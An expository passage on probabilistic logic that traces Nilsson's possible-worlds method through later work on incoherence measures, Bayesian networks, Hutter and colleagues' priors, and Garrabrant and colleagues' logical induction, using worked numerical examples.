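Bacchus found a similar problem in work by Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl on default rules, which allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Suppose that for every individual, the probability of flying is 0.99 if it is a bird and 0.01 if it is a penguin, and that all penguins are birds. Then no individual can have more than about a 1% chance of being a penguin, because it has at most a 1% chance of being a flightless bird, and nearly all penguins are flightless birds. Bacchus derived a looser limit of about 50%.

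He also concluded that one must doubt that penguins exist, but this does not follow. If exactly one of 100 birds is a penguin and each is equally likely to be the one, a penguin certainly exists even though each bird has only a 1% chance of being it. The rules are instead a problem because they prevent anyone from being confident that a particular bird is a penguin.

Joseph Halpern's "An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability" (1990) distinguished two uses of probability. In one, probabilities apply to individuals within a world, so "90% of birds fly" means that a bird drawn at random has a 0.9 chance of flying. In the other, they apply to possible worlds, as Nilsson's do, and express beliefs such as "Tweety probably flies". Halpern also combined the two to express degrees of belief about statistics. Moving from a statistic to a belief about Tweety still requires an assumption, for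 instance that Tweety is equally likely to be any bird.

The same distinction applies to the digits of π. A coherent reasoner can be certain that about a tenth of the first million digits are 7s, but still cannot assign a probability of one in ten to any particular digit being a 7.

Nilsson's method also required all the input probabilities to hold at once, so it could not express "either this probability is right or that one is". In 1990, Ronald Fagin, Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo introduced a logic that allows such statements, as well as sums of probabilities. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) describes their logic as essentially a formalisation of Nilsson's, and notes that deciding whether its statements can be true is still NP-complete. *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* gives an algorithm for "either-or" statements and an example with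 two bars. Alice, Bob and Charlie will go to their favourite bars tonight with probabilities 6/7, 5/7 and 4/7, and exactly two of them will be at the first bar. Their probabilities of being at the first bar must therefore add up to 2. They would add up to 15/7 if all three preferred that bar, and they add up to 2 only if Charlie alone prefers the second.

### Measuring incoherence

Nilsson suggested replacing incoherent probabilities with nearby coherent ones but did not say how to measure "nearby". *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* already covered how to calculate the minimal changes needed for coherence. Matthias Thimm's "Inconsistency Measures for Probabilistic Logics" (2013) measured how incoherent a set of probabilities is by its distance from a coherent set.

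The geologist gave P a probability of 0.3 and P→Q a probability of 0.5. At least one of the two sentences is always true, so their probabilities must add up to at least 1, and she has to raise them by a total of at least 0.2. If she measures the change by adding the two increases, any way of splitting 0.2 between the sentences is equally close. If she uses straight-line distance, the only closest pair is 0.4 and 0.6. The choice of distance therefore affects the corrected probabilities as well as the score.

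The 0.2 by which the geologist's probabilities fall short also corresponds to a guaranteed betting loss. Finger presents Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them. At the geologist's prices, a bookmaker can buy one ticket on each sentence for 80 cents in total. Each ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true, and at least one must pay, so he gains at least 20 cents.

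Such a measure of incoherence requires knowing which worlds are possible. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one in ten to the digit in the 87,653rd place of π being a 7. That probability is 0.9 away from coherence if the digit is a 7 and 0.1 away if it isn't, so nobody can tell how far off it is without calculating the digit.

Su-shing Chen's *Some Extensions of Probabilistic Logic*, an early response to Nilsson, instead kept the contradictory worlds. Chen was thinking of conflicting rules, as when Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Dick is both a Quaker and a Republican. He distributed weight over sets of worlds, contradictory or not, and gave each sentence a range from the weight that supports it to the weight that does not count against it. This approach can represent someone who has not yet noticed a contradiction, but Chen did not explain how further reasoning should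 shift the weight.

### Why Bayesian networks became the usual tool

Finger and De Bona write that early attempts to implement Nilsson's method led people to believe the problem was very hard, and they cite his short retrospective, "Probabilistic Logic Revisited" (1993). They add that later programs, including those that handled 140 variables, rarely if ever solved practical problems.

Many researchers turned instead to Bayesian networks, which Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* did much to popularise. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables it directly depends on. An expert gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Multiplying these probabilities gives a single distribution over all the worlds.

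For a fault and copper, the network needs three numbers: the probability of a fault, the probability of copper if there is a fault, and the probability of copper if there isn't. The geologist's original premises set the first at 0.7 and the second at about 0.86 but don't determine the third, so the probability of copper could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. If she sets the third number at 0.5, the probability of copper is 0.75.

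In a Bayesian network, experts can enter conditional probabilities directly, and any numbers from 0 to 1 in the tables are coherent. A chain of 20 true-or-false variables needs only 39 numbers, although it has more than a million worlds. But the expert must fill in every number and accept the independence assumptions that the missing arrows represent. Exact calculation can still be very slow. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general.

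The two approaches are closer when the expert leaves out some of the network's numbers. *Probabilistic satisfiability and decomposition* compares PSAT with a network of this kind by Linda van der Gaag and finds that both give the same bounds. The diagram's structure also makes column generation more efficient by breaking the problem into smaller parts.

Henderson, Simmons and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Logic for Multi-source Heterogeneous Information Fusion*, add independence directly to Nilsson's logic by treating the basic statements as independent, which often produces a single probability. If P and P→Q both have probability 0.7, Nilsson's bounds for Q are 0.4 and 0.7, and independence gives 0.571. But if faults and copper are independent, the geologist learns nothing about copper from finding a fault, so the rule connecting them no longer serves its purpose.

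Henderson and colleagues also show that their method works on chains of up to 150 statements, and say that Nilsson's cannot handle very long chains. The second claim is true if one builds the whole semantic tree, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues had already proved that such chains are among the easy cases.

### Nilsson's worlds in a 2026 robot design

Majkić applies Nilsson's semantics in a 2026 design for robots that combine neural networks with logic. The robot marks each sentence as true, false, unknown or inconsistent. It then calculates probabilities for the unknown sentences from a distribution over possible worlds. Neural networks compute this distribution by maximizing entropy.

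Majkić also addresses logical omniscience. His robot can know that a triangle is equilateral without yet knowing that it is equiangular, because the logic treats these as separate propositions until the robot takes the step that connects them. This doesn't change how the robot calculates probabilities, so two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds still get the same probability, even if the robot has not worked out that they are equivalent.

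## From Nilsson's worlds to logical induction

Nilsson's method assumes logical omniscience because it builds possible worlds only from combinations of truth values already known to be consistent. Suppose the sentences being assigned probabilities are the axioms of arithmetic, each with probability 1, and D, the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If D is true, no world combines the axioms with "not D", so D gets probability 1 before anyone has proved it.

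Nilsson's approximation for large problems limits the number of worlds, but he still checked each combination of truth values for consistency before adding it as a column.

A user could avoid the problem by leaving the axioms off the list. D would then be a basic statement like "there is copper under this hill", which the user could give a probability of one in ten. But the program could not connect D with any calculation about π. Putting the axioms back would restore that connection, but it would also bring back all their consequences at once.

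Another option is to allow contradictory worlds. *Nilsson's Probabilistic Entailment Extended to Dempster-Shafer Theory* revisits its author's earlier attempt to model default reasoning by adding inconsistent columns to Nilsson's matrix.

### Nilsson's question for every sentence

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) returned to Nilsson's question of what probability a sentence should have, given the probabilities of some others. They worked in higher-order logic, which can generalize about functions and properties as well as objects, and wanted one probability distribution to cover all its sentences. They cite Nilsson on the need to represent uncertain knowledge and on choosing the least biased distribution when the premises allow several.

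Their test for coherence also resembles his. They take every combination of true and false for the listed sentences and give each a weight of at least 0. Combinations that cannot occur get a weight of 0. The remaining combinations are Nilsson's worlds.

To get the probability of any other sentence from these weights, Hutter and colleagues start with a prior, a distribution over all sentences that they choose before considering the premises. They then change it as little as the premises allow, using relative entropy to measure the change.

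In the geologist's example, the premises give probability 0.6 to a fault with copper and 0.1 to a fault without copper, which leaves 0.3 for no fault. The prior divides that 0.3 between copper and no copper. If it gives copper a 50% chance when there is no fault, the probability of copper is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, the same as Nilsson's maximum entropy figure. If it gives copper a 20% chance, the answer is 0.66. Adding an unrelated sentence about rain to the list no longer changes the result, because the prior already covers that sentence, but someone has to choose the prior.

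Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior that could learn general claims from examples, and they identified two conditions for this:

- **The Gaifman condition.** The probability of "all ravens are black" must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n ravens are black.
- **The Cournot condition.** Every sentence that is true in at least one "separating" model must have a probability above 0. In a separating model, whenever two functions that the language can name differ, they give different results for some input that it can also name.

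They proved that a prior meeting both conditions exists for any countable vocabulary. They also proved that a prior meets both conditions if and only if it can confirm every general claim that has a separating model.

Otherwise, examples may never raise a generalization's probability. Suppose each raven independently has a 50% chance of being black. The probability that the first n are all black is then 1/2ⁿ, so "all ravens are black" has probability 0, and no number of black ravens can raise it. If the prior instead gives that sentence a probability of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 as before, the sentence's probability after n black ravens is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ), which is about 0.99 after ten ravens.

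This approach can learn from evidence, but it still assumes logical omniscience. Hutter and colleagues show that if the premises are certain, all their consequences have probability 1.

The Gaifman condition rules out some doubts that coherence allows. A coherent reasoner can be unsure whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the claim that it is consistent is equivalent to an endless series of simpler claims: the first possible proof does not end in a contradiction, nor does the second, and so on. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each of these simpler claims is provable and has probability 1. The Gaifman condition then requires the claim of consistency to have probability 1 as well.

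Applying the same argument to sentences with more layers of "every" and "some" gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. No program can compute these values, or even produce estimates that converge to them, because truth in arithmetic is too complex.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit Will Sawin and Abram Demski (2013) with proving that the distribution has no computable approximation. Hutter and colleagues had called their example of a reasoning agent fictitious because many of its steps are incomputable, and they left finding workable approximations as an open problem.

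### What the logical induction paper cites

Demski had proposed a computable alternative in "Logical Prior Probability" (2012). Its probabilities become coherent in the limit, as those of logical induction do. Garrabrant and colleagues use Demski's framework, but they think the main advantage of their own method is that its probabilities become reasonable well before proofs are found.

"Logical Induction" takes its definition of coherence from Gaifman and cites Hutter and colleagues for a desirable distribution that no program can approximate. It describes Matthias Thimm's work on inconsistent knowledge bases as perhaps the closest related work. Nilsson is not in its reference list, so the documented connection is indirect, through Hutter and colleagues, who cite him.

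The influences they acknowledge most strongly include Dutch book arguments, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and a 2012 learning algorithm by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock that used betting markets.

Garrabrant and colleagues also discuss a 1996 book by Ernest Adams, who co-wrote one of the papers in Nilsson's bibliography. Adams used logic to draw conclusions about an unknown probability distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as the reverse, because it uses probability to estimate logical facts. The same contrast applies to Nilsson, who also used logic to constrain an unknown distribution.

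### A market in unproved sentences

Logical induction proceeds in days. Each day, a program called a deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

A world here is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences of the language, even a contradictory one. A world survives on a given day if it makes every theorem on the list true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". These rules treat a sentence that begins with "every" or "some" as a single unit, so a program can check any finite part of a world with a truth table. D can therefore be true in some surviving worlds and false in others until the theorems on the list determine its truth value.

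The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders are programs that use the history of prices to decide how many shares to buy or sell. They don't need to interpret the sentences. For instance, a trader can compare the prices of a sentence and its double negation, then buy shares in the cheaper one and sell shares in the other.

A trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents would have no workable price, because traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. If a trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, the trader does neither at some price in between.

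A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, with both calculated each day over the worlds not yet ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is on the list of theorems, each share is worth $1 in every remaining world. The trader then gains 50 cents a day forever, and its possible losses never exceed what it spent before the sentence was listed.

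A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if it computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

Coherence in the limit follows from this definition. If the price of a theorem settled below $1, a trader could profit by buying it every day. If a price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. Each price must therefore converge, and by similar arguments the limiting prices are the probabilities given by a single distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms.

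Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices. Their program combines a growing collection of efficient traders into one large trader, and limits how much each can lose. On day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader's orders can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the large trader can never gain more than $1 in total. If any of its members could exploit the market, the large trader's gains would also grow without limit, so none of them can.

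### Two claims that cannot both be true

Suppose prg is a slow computer program that gives one output for each input. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claims "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1", which cannot both be true. Let the market price them at 70 and 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and must pay $1 for each claim that is true:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
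|---|---|---|---|---|
| prg(7) = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| prg(7) = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trader's gain | −$0.70 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $1.30 |

Until the deductive process establishes that the claims are incompatible, all four worlds remain and the trader could lose 70 cents. Afterwards, world 1 is ruled out and the trader is certain to gain at least 30 cents.

The first two rows of the table form a matrix like Nilsson's V, and the deduction removes the column (1,1), which Nilsson would have left out from the start. With all four columns, the consistent region is a square that contains the prices (0.7, 0.6). Without (1,1), the region is the triangle where the two prices add up to at most 1. The prices 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, and the excess of 0.3 is the trader's guaranteed gain.

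A deduction can also remove the column (0,0). In another of their examples, a trader pays $5 for ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents. The deductive process then proves that at least one of the two is true. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

A single gain of 30 cents is not exploitation, but suppose the same overpricing occurs for prg(8), prg(9) and so on, with each proof of incompatibility taking longer than the last. A trader can sell one overpriced pair, wait for the proof, then sell another. It never has more than one pair at risk, and its gains grow without limit if the overpricing keeps recurring.

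A logical inductor's prices must therefore stop allowing this strategy. For large n, the prices of "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1" on day n must add up to no more than about $1, even if the proof that the two sentences are incompatible won't be found until much later. The prices move towards Nilsson's smaller region while the column (1,1) is still in the matrix.

The same reasoning applies to the digits of π. If no efficient method can predict distant digits, about a tenth of the digits in any set a trader can pick out will be 7s. A trader could profit if the market kept pricing claims that a distant digit is 7 well above or below 10 cents. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents as the digits get more distant, and each price stays near 10 cents until more is known about its digit.

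### How the two methods compare

| | Nilsson's method | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A finite list of sentences, most with given probabilities | A growing list of theorems |
| Worlds | Combinations already found to be consistent | Combinations that the theorems so far have not ruled out |
| Result | A range for one new sentence | A price for every sentence, each day |
| New information | Extra constraints can only narrow the range | A price can rise or fall |
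| Cost | NP-complete for sentences without "every" or "some"; may never finish in first-order logic | Computable, but far too slow to use |

The difference in worlds is easy to remove for a finite list of sentences. The modified version of Nilsson's procedure described earlier drops combinations of truth values as a proof search rules them out, much as logical induction does. But it still allows D any probability from 0 to 1 until someone computes the digit.

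Maximum entropy could pick a number within that range, possibly the right one. If the list has ten sentences, one for each possible value of the digit, and the program has deduced that exactly one is true, maximum entropy gives each a probability of one in ten. But if D is the only sentence on the list, maximum entropy gives it a probability of one half.

Maximum entropy also doesn't learn from similar cases. Suppose prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and has output 0 for 90% of the inputs tried so far, with no pattern an efficient program could detect. If the list simply records these results, maximum entropy still gives each output a probability of one third for the next input. If the 90% rate continues, a logical inductor's price for an output of 0 approaches 90 cents.

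Logical induction, however, cannot directly use the geologist's estimates of 0.7 and 0.9, because its only input is a list of sentences that are certain. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of those sentences could record observations, such as the bits of a webcam image. Logical induction's prices would then reflect both empirical and logical uncertainty, but the researchers left this idea for later work.

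### The limits of logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by trying possible lists of prices one after another. They gave no definite running time because it depends on the order in which the program goes through traders and prices.

Their guarantees also apply only in the long run. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, since no trader can make unlimited gains from one bad day. The definition therefore does not limit how wrong the price of D can be on any particular day.

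It is also impossible for a program to calculate in advance how long to wait for accurate prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this by showing that such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no program can do. Suppose it gave a deadline by which the price of any theorem must have risen above a chosen level, such as 99 cents, for good. To test a sentence, one could search for a proof while also checking whether the sentence's price was still at or below some such level after the deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the check eventually finds a level that the price is still at or below after the deadline.

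Logical induction also fails the Gaifman condition. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so a logical inductor based on its theorems gives that claim a final price strictly between $0 and $1. The distribution of Hutter and colleagues would give the claim probability 1, but no program can approximate that distribution.

Finally, a user cannot make the algorithm focus on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant and colleagues thought a practical version might use a small collection of simple traders in a limited area of mathematics, with approximate methods for setting prices, but they had not tested this idea.
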